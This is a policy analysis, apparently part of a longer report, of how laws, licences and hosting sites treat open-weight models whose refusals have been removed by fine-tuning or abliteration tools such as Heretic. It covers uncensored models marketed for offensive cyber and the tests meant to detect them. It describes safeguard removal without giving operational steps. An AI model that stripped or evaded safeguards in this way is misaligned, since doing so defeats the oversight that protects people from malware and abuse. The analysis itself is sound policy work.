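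Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would cover models with the most advanced capabilities and override state AI laws.

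The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September 2026, so nobody outside the talks could say whether a modifier would count as a developer. The answer would matter for open weights because a power to block releases works on a company that has not yet published its model, but is much less useful against a person who uploads a retrained copy, especially if the original is already on thousands of computers. If the duty of care covered foreseeable modifications, the government could consider whether people would remove the model's refusals before deciding whether to allow the original release.

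### Intent, effect and foreseeable misuse in official guidance

Official guidance gives more weight to intent than these laws do, but usually to the intent of a hypothetical attacker. The US standards agency NIST published drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in July 2024 and January 2025. The drafts are about deliberate misuse and are written for developers, who have to anticipate what malicious actors might do. They are not mainly about companies that weaken a model's refusals by accident, although a malicious actor could later find such a model useful.

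A 2023 executive order, in force when both drafts came out, defined a dual-use foundation model by its dangerous capabilities. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards meant to prevent their use. This is close to the European position that safeguards don't change a model's class.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has contributed to the subject mainly through research. Several of its researchers helped write *Deep Ignorance*, which includes experiments that measure how retraining changes a model, regardless of the trainer's intent.

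The *International AI Safety Report 2026* combines the two approaches. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions, a distinction based partly on intent. But they warn that once weights are public, it can be hard to distinguish malicious uses from legitimate ones. Intent therefore helps them explain how harm might happen, but is much less useful to an official deciding what to do about a modified model found online.

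The Code of Practice relies most clearly on foreseeable misuse. A signatory assessing a model's risks has to consider the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, but it doesn't have to identify any of them or wait for one to act. It has to judge what such people could do with the weights and decide on release accordingly. This avoids having to prove what a particular modifier wanted. It also means that Europe's main safeguard against malicious fine-tuning is a judgement the original developer makes before releasing the model.

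## What licences and hosting sites prohibit

A developer's licence can restrict what people do with a model's weights, and the sites that host copies have their own rules. These terms differ in whether they prohibit removing the model's refusals or only certain uses of the modified model.

### Licences for five models

Developers often put their restrictions in an acceptable use policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that such a policy lists the types of content users may not generate and the fields in which they may not use the model.

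Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 allows people to modify the model, but the accompanying policy bans many uses, including creating malware. It also bans deliberately removing or circumventing safety measures. The Financial Times meant no harm when it removed the model's refusals as a demonstration of how easy this was, but the ban, read literally, still applies because it doesn't depend on motive.

Earlier Gemma models are covered by Google's own *Gemma Terms of Use*, which let people modify the models but forbid using "any of the Gemma Services" for purposes on a separate list, including attempts to circumvent safety filters. A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights and isn't obviously a filter, so it is less clear than under Meta's policy whether abliteration breaks the rule.

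Google dropped these terms for Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of banned uses. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google praises the licence for its "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer. Both companies therefore gave up their contractual objection to refusal removal at about the time that removing refusals became easy.

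OpenAI also uses Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss but adds a very short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. In a help article, OpenAI invites people to "fine-tune or adapt the models with your preferred open tooling". Its licence therefore permits the anti-refusal training that OpenAI's researchers call malicious fine-tuning.

Z.AI's terms for GLM-5.3 are looser still. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes them as close to the MIT licence, apart from one clause that applies above $10 billion. The MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell copies.

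| Model | Changing the model | Removing safeguards | Using the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | Allowed | Banned | Long list of banned uses |
| Gemma 3 | Allowed | Ban on circumventing "safety filters" | Long list of banned uses |
| Gemma 4 | Allowed | No rule | No rule |
| gpt-oss | Allowed | No rule | Users must obey the law |
| GLM-5.3 | Allowed | No rule | No rule for ordinary users |

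The novelist who removes a model's refusals to write her burglary scene would break Meta's terms for Llama 3.3 but not OpenAI's terms for gpt-oss. The fraudster would break both companies' terms. Neither of them would break the licence for GLM-5.3, though the fraudster, unlike the novelist, would still be breaking the law.

### Enforcing a licence after release

A developer that discovers a breach can end the offender's licence or sue, but it must first identify the offender. People who run a modified model on their own computers don't have to tell anyone. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). People can also modify a model quickly. Weidmann, who created Heretic, told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's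 safeguards within 90 minutes of its release.

Published copies are easier to act against because the developer can ask the host to remove them. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices from people who believe an upload infringes their intellectual property. If the uploader sends a valid counter-notification, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, part of an independent archive of websites' terms.

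A developer using this procedure against an uncensored model would probably have to argue that it owns copyright in the weights, which is legally unsettled, and that the uncensored copy breaches its licence. Meta could try this with an uncensored Llama 3.3. Google could not argue that an uncensored Gemma 4 breaches its licence if the maker had kept the required notices, because Apache 2.0 allows people to publish modified versions.

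There is little sign that developers are trying to enforce these terms. When the Financial Times asked about altered models, Google replied that "abliteration is a known technical challenge facing all open models" and described its testing before release, The Irish Times reported. Meta declined to comment. Restrictive terms don't seem to have deterred people from modifying Llama. In a survey by 10a Labs, 52% of the uncensored models with an identifiable Western base model came from Llama. Llama's terms have changed between versions, so not all of these models break them.

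### Hugging Face's written rule

Whether Hugging Face's content policy restricts a model depends mostly on what the model is for. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* quotes the policy as restricting "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and, separately, "Content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, clear violations are "subject to immediate action", and Hugging Face can remove the content or suspend the account.

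The words about malicious code fit an upload that carries malware much better than a model that can write it, because a file of weights doesn't attempt anything. Read more broadly, they could cover a great many models, since almost any good coding model can write malware if somebody gets it to comply. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. One account had labelled two models "uncensored" and hidden in them a program for taking over Windows computers. These files endanger whoever downloads them, whether or not the model refuses anything.

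Neither restriction mentions refusals or safeguards. The policy also contains a broader duty to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that an upload could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. That duty depends on foreseeable misuse rather than purpose, so it could apply to an uncensored model with a harmless description. However, ConductAtlas labels it as a rule for Australian users. Hugging Face can also moderate content outside the listed categories case by case, under a clause that ConductAtlas criticises for defining no criteria.

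### One model removed, thousands left

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". But in July the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", and many of them remain (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

The same creator still offers another abliterated GLM-5.3, with the same name except for the words "for offensive cyber". Users must accept conditions to download the files, and the creator claims that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. If its weights are identical to those of the version Hugging Face removed, the same model is still available under a different description.

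A rule about advertised purpose would explain the different treatment of these two models, but not why another model stayed up. Stokel-Walker found another creator's GLM-5.3 derivative, described on its page as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creator claims that it produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) in tests. "Offensive" is also the ordinary word for authorised attacks that test a system's security, so the label alone doesn't prove a criminal purpose, but that applies equally to both models.

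Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and not the others. It may have applied a rule that outsiders can't see, or it may have acted on a complaint about one page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that users can report a repository by giving a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and that the report opens a public discussion.

Hugging Face's older statements don't settle the matter. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a case-by-case approach that considers a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people use it. *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, which is a good basis for judging a model that undresses people in photographs. Consent is much less helpful for judging a model that writes malware, because the future victims don't appear in the model or its description.

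Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to its content policy by 21 October, and the version archived in August was dated 10 April 2025. The October removal therefore seems to have happened under the old wording, though enforcement could have changed.

### GitHub and Ollama

GitHub is more explicit about security tools. It allows dual-use content and states in its policy, "We assume positive intention". It reserves the right to restrict such content in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an ongoing attack or malware campaign. This helps explain how GitHub can host Heretic while prohibiting direct support for unlawful attacks.

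GitHub bans any project built to help people make sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda or nonconsensual intimate images with AI tools, and any project that even suggests doing so. It judges each project in context, including how its developers configured and marketed it, so a developer can't avoid the rule just by deleting one sentence from a description.

Many applications get uncensored models through Ollama, a program with its own library of models. In 10a Labs' survey, 43% of applications mentioned Ollama in their instructions, compared with 14% that mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Dolphin is available on Ollama by default, so Ollama evidently doesn't exclude a model just because its maker removed the refusals.

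Removing a file from one site doesn't remove it from the other. Faisal reports that after Hugging Face disabled the five malicious repositories, a copy of one file was still available on Ollama. That file contains a trojan, and hardly anyone would defend hosting it, so an uncensored model that some people consider legitimate is even more likely to remain on one site after the other removes it.

### Judging the description or the behaviour

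A host that removes models based on their advertised purpose can decide from little more than the model's page. It also leaves alone the many model makers who object to refusals on principle. But an uploader can evade the rule by describing the model neutrally. People looking for an attack model will then find it harder to pick out from thousands of others, but anyone who already has the link is unaffected.

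Descriptions also don't reliably indicate how people will use a tool. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an experiment in which AI Forensics, a European non-profit, put an image-editing tool on Hugging Face with no adult label and collected people's requests without generating images. Of the 1,081 submissions it received within a week, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those targeted a minor.

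Testing a tool can reveal a harmful use that a neutral description hides. AI Forensics gave nine popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version, and seven complied. A single request was informative because undressing a stranger's photograph is itself the harm. The tools ran on Hugging Face's site, where a host can filter the results, which it can't do with downloaded weights. Only 3% of all the tools AI Forensics audited filtered their output at all.

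A test of uncensored chatbots would be harder to interpret, because the same code for exploiting a software flaw can help a criminal break in or help a company check its own repairs. Refusal rates don't distinguish these uses either. Requiring a high refusal rate would remove base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which were never trained to refuse, along with the models that researchers use to study safeguards.

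A capability test would catch even more models. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with all harmful requests after its safety restrictions were removed. A host that treated the exploit result as grounds for removal would have to take down Z.AI's original model too. Removing models only for their compliance would again affect legitimate users.

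The host could keep the number of tests manageable by testing only the 6,500 labelled models. Sokhansanj used 50 unsafe requests to test uncensored models. Putting the same requests to 3 million models would produce 150 million answers to grade, compared with 325,000 for the labelled models. But choosing models by label would again miss those with neutral descriptions.

Lin and colleagues offer another way to find unlabelled models, by tracing their ancestry. They built a network of models and datasets from the information on Hugging Face, labelled a few as censored or uncensored, and used machine learning to estimate the status of the rest. For example, they conclude that Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 is probably uncensored because it comes from a base model without moderation and from data whose makers had deliberately removed alignment content. The method could give a host a list of models to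 test, but it depends on uploaders stating honestly what they used, and a model's ancestry doesn't reveal its maker's purpose.

Experts disagree about how much a host should tolerate. 何 (2026) gives several of their views in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's report. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the basis for abliteration, wants research into ways of customising models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

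For general uncensored chatbots, it is still more defensible to remove a model for its purpose than for its behaviour, provided the host looks beyond the title and treats similar claims alike. For tools that undress people in images, a behavioural test is better, because the pictures are just as harmful however the tool is described.

### What a removal achieves

Removing a model's original page doesn't remove its copies. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. Other people usually post these under their own accounts, and some are on other sites.

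A larger example is the disappearance of Triangle104, an account that had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of all those in the survey. The account seems to have chosen models by words such as "uncensored". Its profile and models are no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why. 10a Labs says copies of the models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many models became unavailable.

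Action against large repackagers would affect more copies than action against makers, most of whom published only one model. The account mradermacher alone produced 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total. But it runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions, so demand for its work would remain if the account were closed. Removing a whole account can also take down many ordinary models, especially if it belongs to the repackager who converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds.

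Users can also organise to save models before a ban takes effect. In 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, following pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users coordinated on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The advance warning gave them time to move much of the collection.

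After Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* gave Hugging Face the addresses of models, it removed only some of them. A host with a clear rule can therefore still leave material online after someone has pointed it out.

Removing a model still makes it harder to find for people who would not look on another site. Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing the results to everyone. The effect of removals probably depends more on which copies are removed than on how many. Because many applications rely on Ollama, withdrawing a popular Dolphin model from its library could inconvenience more people, including those who use Dolphin to summarise documents, than deleting hundreds of obscure repositories from Hugging Face.

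## Where the definitions disagree and what that changes for policy

Hugging Face can leave a model online that OpenAI cites as an example of malicious fine-tuning, and both companies can be applying their own definitions correctly. The table compares six modified models under five tests:

- OpenAI's sense covers training that stops a model refusing or makes it better at something dangerous.
- The academic sense, as *A Few Steps Further* defines it, requires an attacker who wants a model that complies with harmful requests and still works well.
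- Under the EU's compute test, a modifier normally takes on a provider's duties by using more than a third of the original training compute.
- The host's rule is Hugging Face's content policy.
- The purpose test covers models that somebody made or adapted mainly to cause harm.

"Yes" means that the model counts as malicious or, in the EU and host columns, that the rule applies to it. The table assumes the hobbyist retrained the chatbot. If the hobbyist had used abliteration, the first two answers in that row would strictly be "no".

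| Modified model | OpenAI's sense | Academic sense | EU compute test | Host's rule | Purpose test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 1776 | Yes | Only if it also complies with harmful requests | No | No | No |
| A hobbyist's uncensored chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Usually no | Usually no |
| A laboratory's helpful-only version | Yes | Yes, except that nobody is attacking | No | No, because it is unpublished | No |
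| A customer-service model that lost refusals by accident | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| A biology model made more capable and published | Yes | No | Probably no | No | No |
| An image model trained for abuse | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's definition and the purpose test give opposite or nearly opposite answers in every row except the customer-service model's. OpenAI wanted to know what other people could do with gpt-oss, so its definition leaves out the modifier's purpose. It also covers only the severe harms in the company's framework. An image model trained to depict child abuse therefore falls outside it, although almost everyone would readily call that model malicious.

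The customer-service model is unclear because Wallace and colleagues don't discuss refusals lost by accident. They accept that harmless training can produce dangerous capability as a by-product, but they describe anti-refusal training as something a malicious actor does. The academic answer also depends on the author, and Huang and colleagues, who write of "unintentional attackers", would probably change it to "yes".

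The biology model gets a "no" in the academic column because it might refuse every openly harmful request. Someone could still get expert help by describing a failed experiment without mentioning its purpose. The academic answer for the image model is unclear because *A Few Steps Further* defines harm by a language model's answers.

The EU column has no "yes". This is less of a failure than it looks, because the compute test determines who has to document a model and, if it is among the most capable, assess its risks. The laboratory already has those duties for its own model, however little compute the extra training used.

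Hugging Face's "yes" for the image model is weaker than the table suggests. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* says the policy prohibits sexual content involving minors, but a file of weights contains no pictures. The "yes" therefore relies partly on the uploader's duty to reduce the risk of misuse, which ConductAtlas elsewhere labels a rule for Australian users.

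### Matching the definition to the decision

Before a release, nobody outside the company has modified the model, so there is no modifier's purpose to judge. The developer has to estimate the worst that people could do with the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card says that an assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The word "feasibly" matters because an attacker with unlimited money could train a new model instead of modifying gpt-oss.

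Suppose a government instead allowed a release only if the model's refusals survived malicious fine-tuning in the academic sense. *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (University of Waterloo, 2026) reports that researchers at the university and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. The rule would have blocked all 21, including any too weak to help with anything dangerous. The finding is good evidence that refusals won't stop a determined person, but it doesn't show which of these models are more dangerous.

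A host deciding which models to take down needs criteria it can observe, such as a model's description, files and answers. The technique used to make the model is a poor criterion. A host that banned only retraining, which is what 10a Labs means by "malicious fine-tuning", would miss most new uncensored models, because Heretic, which uses abliteration, accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. Users would have no particular reason to care which technique an account had used, but the ban would apply to SicariusSicariiStuff, which has retrained models since January 2024, and not to MuXodious, which used Heretic on 72 families of base models in 79 days.

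Hosts may get better evidence of a model's origins in future. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from the weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A host that had removed a model could use these to look for its relatives without relying on what uploaders say. The host would still have to decide which models to remove in the first place.

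Criminal liability, however, should require proof of what the person intended or knew, because a conviction can send someone to prison. If a law punished anyone who made a model more willing to answer harmful requests, the engineers behind the customer-service chatbot could be guilty of an offence for training it on ordinary transcripts.

Knowledge is sometimes easier to establish than purpose. 10a Labs calculates that uncensored models make up between 6% and 80% of the output of each of the three largest repackagers. The 6% is hard to reconcile with 10a Labs' other figures for the same account, which imply about 1.4%, but either number suggests that the repackager converts models indiscriminately. A repackager at 80% would struggle to claim ignorance, but that wouldn't prove that it wanted anyone to commit a crime.

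Incident statistics should count what people do with models. Monthly production of original uncensored models nearly quadrupled after Heretic appeared. Counting each of these models as an incident would show a similar rise in AI misuse without evidence that anyone was harmed. It would also miss misuse of unmodified models. For example, CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and they didn't need to change Claude's weights to do so.

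Even a careful count of actual use would miss a larger share of the misuse of open-weight models than of closed ones. Anthropic could detect the misuse of Claude because it runs the model on a system it oversees, whereas nobody has the same view of a model running on a private computer. Reported incidents could therefore make closed models look more dangerous than open-weight ones even if they aren't.

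### A precedent in cybercrime law

Governments have had a similar argument about hacking software. The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001, requires countries to criminalise certain tools as well as the attacks people carry out with them. Article 6 covers producing, selling, importing or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data or interference with computer systems.

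The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) explains why the drafters chose the word "primarily". They rejected covering only tools designed exclusively or specifically for crime, because they thought prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove it. They also rejected covering every tool and letting guilt depend on intent alone. As a compromise, they required that a tool be objectively designed or adapted primarily for crime, which they expected would usually exclude dual-use tools.

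Article 6 also requires that the person act without right and specifically intend somebody to use the tool for one of the four offences. It exempts tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system, such as the "cracking-devices" that companies build to check their own products.

Article 6 is a useful model for AI. The word "adapted" covers people who change a program somebody else wrote, as modifiers of open-weight models do. A malware generator built on Dolphin could fall under the article if its maker intended it for attacking computers. Most uncensored chatbots and a laboratory's helpful-only version would not. "Making available" includes compiling links to prohibited tools, so removing the files from a website wouldn't necessarily protect someone who kept a directory of links to copies.

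A test of what a tool is "primarily" for is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model than to a virus. An expert can often tell what a virus does by examining its code, but a fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its ordinary abilities. A model trained to break into computers may still translate recipes and correct essays, and a defendant could point to these uses. A court could instead ask what the modification was for. This would work fairly well for training that adds hacking skill, but badly for refusal removal, which adds no such skill and makes the model more likely to comply with many other kinds of requests as well.

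The exemption for testing is also hard to apply to open-weight models. A company can authorise an expert to attack its network, but no comparable owner can authorise a university to remove the refusals from a model that anyone may download and change. Researchers who do this would have to rely on the criminal intent requirement or on a broad reading of "without right".

The Convention deals with fraud and child abuse images in other articles, and Article 6 also does not cover tools for those offences. It would therefore exclude the fraudster's letter-writing model and the image model trained for abuse. It would also exclude a model that helps with a pathogen, because the Convention does not cover biological weapons.

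The Convention also lets countries adopt different rules. They may opt out of much of Article 6, provided they still criminalise the sale or distribution of passwords and similar access data. They may also make possession a crime only when a person has several prohibited tools, on the grounds that the number of tools is evidence of intent. That reasoning is doubtful for models, since someone might download a dozen uncensored ones to see which runs best on a laptop.

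### Proposals for common standards

Most AI policy proposals focus on the decision whether to release a model's weights, where the case for common rules is strongest. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that developers currently make this decision on their own, without shared standards.

Petropoulos and colleagues' main example is gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for more safety testing. They object that the comparison with existing models shifts as new models are released, that it depends on OpenAI's internal framework, and that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. The last objection is fair only if "oversight" means the power to stop a release, because OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models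 of similar capability without comparable evaluations, so outsiders had to rely on the companies' word that the releases were safe.

Petropoulos and colleagues want tiers in which more capable models face stricter conditions before release. For the most dangerous fields, developers might give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as institutions restrict access to medical databases. They also want stronger safeguards and better protection elsewhere in society, such as tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders.

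The tiers would make release decisions easier to compare. However, a model's tier depends on its capability, and the proposal doesn't specify whether evaluators should measure that before or after fine-tuning. The two approaches would have produced very different results on the biology test that gpt-oss refused to answer. Restricting weights to verified users could also fail, since a single user who leaked the files would make the release public.

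Casper and colleagues want standard evaluations of models under tampering. They note that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. Two research groups have built toolkits for such tests, but neither covers the full range of changes an attacker could make. Researchers also don't agree on whether to measure the size of an attack in tokens, training steps, compute or effort. Casper and colleagues warn that without common evaluations, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

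### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

These details have mostly been absent from the public argument over open weights. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that it had 25 signatories at first. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, lists more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models.

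The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a large community can find and fix weaknesses a single company would miss. They also ask the government to invest in shared resources, such as evaluation frameworks.

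The letter's signatories include companies with very different connections to refusal removal. OpenAI introduced MFT as a release test, Perplexity made R1 1776, and Venice commissioned an uncensored model. Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama distribute such models or the tools for making them. They could all sign partly because the letter does not specify which modifications are harmful or what anyone should do about them.

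The signatories do draw a similar line for distillation. They call it a legitimate and widely used technique and ask for targeted measures against unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. The same approach would suit fine-tuning: a government could leave the technique unrestricted and act against particular purposes or results, although it would still need to say which ones.

Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denies that the company has ever advocated a ban on open weights, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

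Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, and he thinks they would have to be global and include China. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, but these two measures have more to do with competition between states than with what people do to published weights.

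The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticises Anthropic's proposals partly on this ground. It says that concern about the wrong state gaining a capability may be a sound basis for American policy, but is "not a safety argument". It also points out that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not involve open weights. The attack is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe, but it is a weaker objection to Amodei's testing proposal, which also covers closed models.

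The larger problem with the proposal is that it doesn't say that testers should retrain an open model before judging it. Amodei acknowledges that developers can't easily apply guardrails to open weights or withdraw the weights after release. If testers examined only the released version, a developer could pass by training the model to refuse harmful requests, and users could then remove the refusals within hours.

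It is also unclear who would test modified versions. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia. The biology start-up in the table takes a model that a large company has already tested and makes it better at one dangerous task. An exemption based on company size would leave the modified version untested. A rule based on the finished model's capability would cover it, but only if someone measured that capability again after the start-up's training.

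### Hidden intent and dual-use effects

Nobody can read intent from a model's weights, as critics of purpose-based definitions point out, and this is a strong reason to keep intent out of release tests and automated moderation. It is a much weaker objection to using intent in criminal law, because courts can infer intent from messages, advertisements, prices and customers. Some people who hide their purpose well will escape prosecution until somebody uses their model, but a law that ignored purpose would also catch the customer-service company.

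Effect-based definitions face the opposite complaint, that nearly every ability has good uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's developer, made a similar point when he told NPR that AI models are tools. The letter's signatories make a related argument about cybersecurity, where the same skill can help an attacker break into a system and a defender find the flaw first.

Amodei disputes that this balance holds everywhere. He worries that in biology, a sufficiently capable model might let an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. He presents this as a question to be tested. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would still leave attackers with an advantage.

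Dual use is therefore a good argument against a single threshold for all harmful effects, but it doesn't rule out thresholds for particular harms. A measurable gain in a novice's ability to produce a pathogen could justify holding back a release, whereas an equally large gain in finding software flaws might not, especially if defenders got access first. Sexual images of children are harmful in themselves, and outside authorised testing it is hard to think of a legitimate use to weigh against that harm.

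### One definition or several terms

A shared definition would let buyers and regulators compare developers' claims that their models resist malicious fine-tuning. Companies would know which modifications bring legal duties, and couldn't satisfy a rule about dangerous capability by reporting a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. Researchers could rely on the same exemption everywhere instead of checking each country's wording.

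But evaluations that share a definition of malicious fine-tuning may still not be comparable, because they can test different versions of it. *A Few Steps Further* describes how Qi and colleagues retested two defences against harmful fine-tuning, RepNoise and TAR. Changes to details such as the random seed, the prompt template or the training data overturned the original conclusions.

A shared procedure would help more. *A Few Steps Further* offers one element of it by measuring harmfulness and capability at 21 points during each attack run, so that a defence could not look strong merely because the researchers had stopped early. Developers could adopt repeated measurement whatever they call the attack.

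A single definition for legal duties would be either too broad or too narrow. If it covered every removal of refusals, OpenAI's safety tests and R1 1776 would count as malicious. If it required bad intent, it would exclude the biology start-up from the risks a developer plans for, although the start-up's model might be the most dangerous in the table. Exemptions could fix some of these problems, but each one would add back a distinction that separate terms would already make.

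Separate terms describe the facts better. "Refusal removal" and "capability training" identify what someone changed, "accidental loss of refusals" covers the customer-service company, and "malicious" can then refer to purpose alone. Casper and colleagues' "tampering" is a useful general word, but they list quantization, the usual way of compressing a model, among the changes known to impair safety. Someone who compresses an ordinary model to fit on a laptop might weaken its refusals without intending to tamper with anything.

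Using several terms also has drawbacks. Companies can choose the one that makes them look best, and journalists will probably keep writing "malicious fine-tuning" because it is short and sounds alarming. But a single label that treats a safety test and a tool for abuse as the same act is worse. The strongest argument for common wording is that researchers need protection under any law that punishes people for a model's behaviour. Such a law should explicitly exempt research on safeguards.
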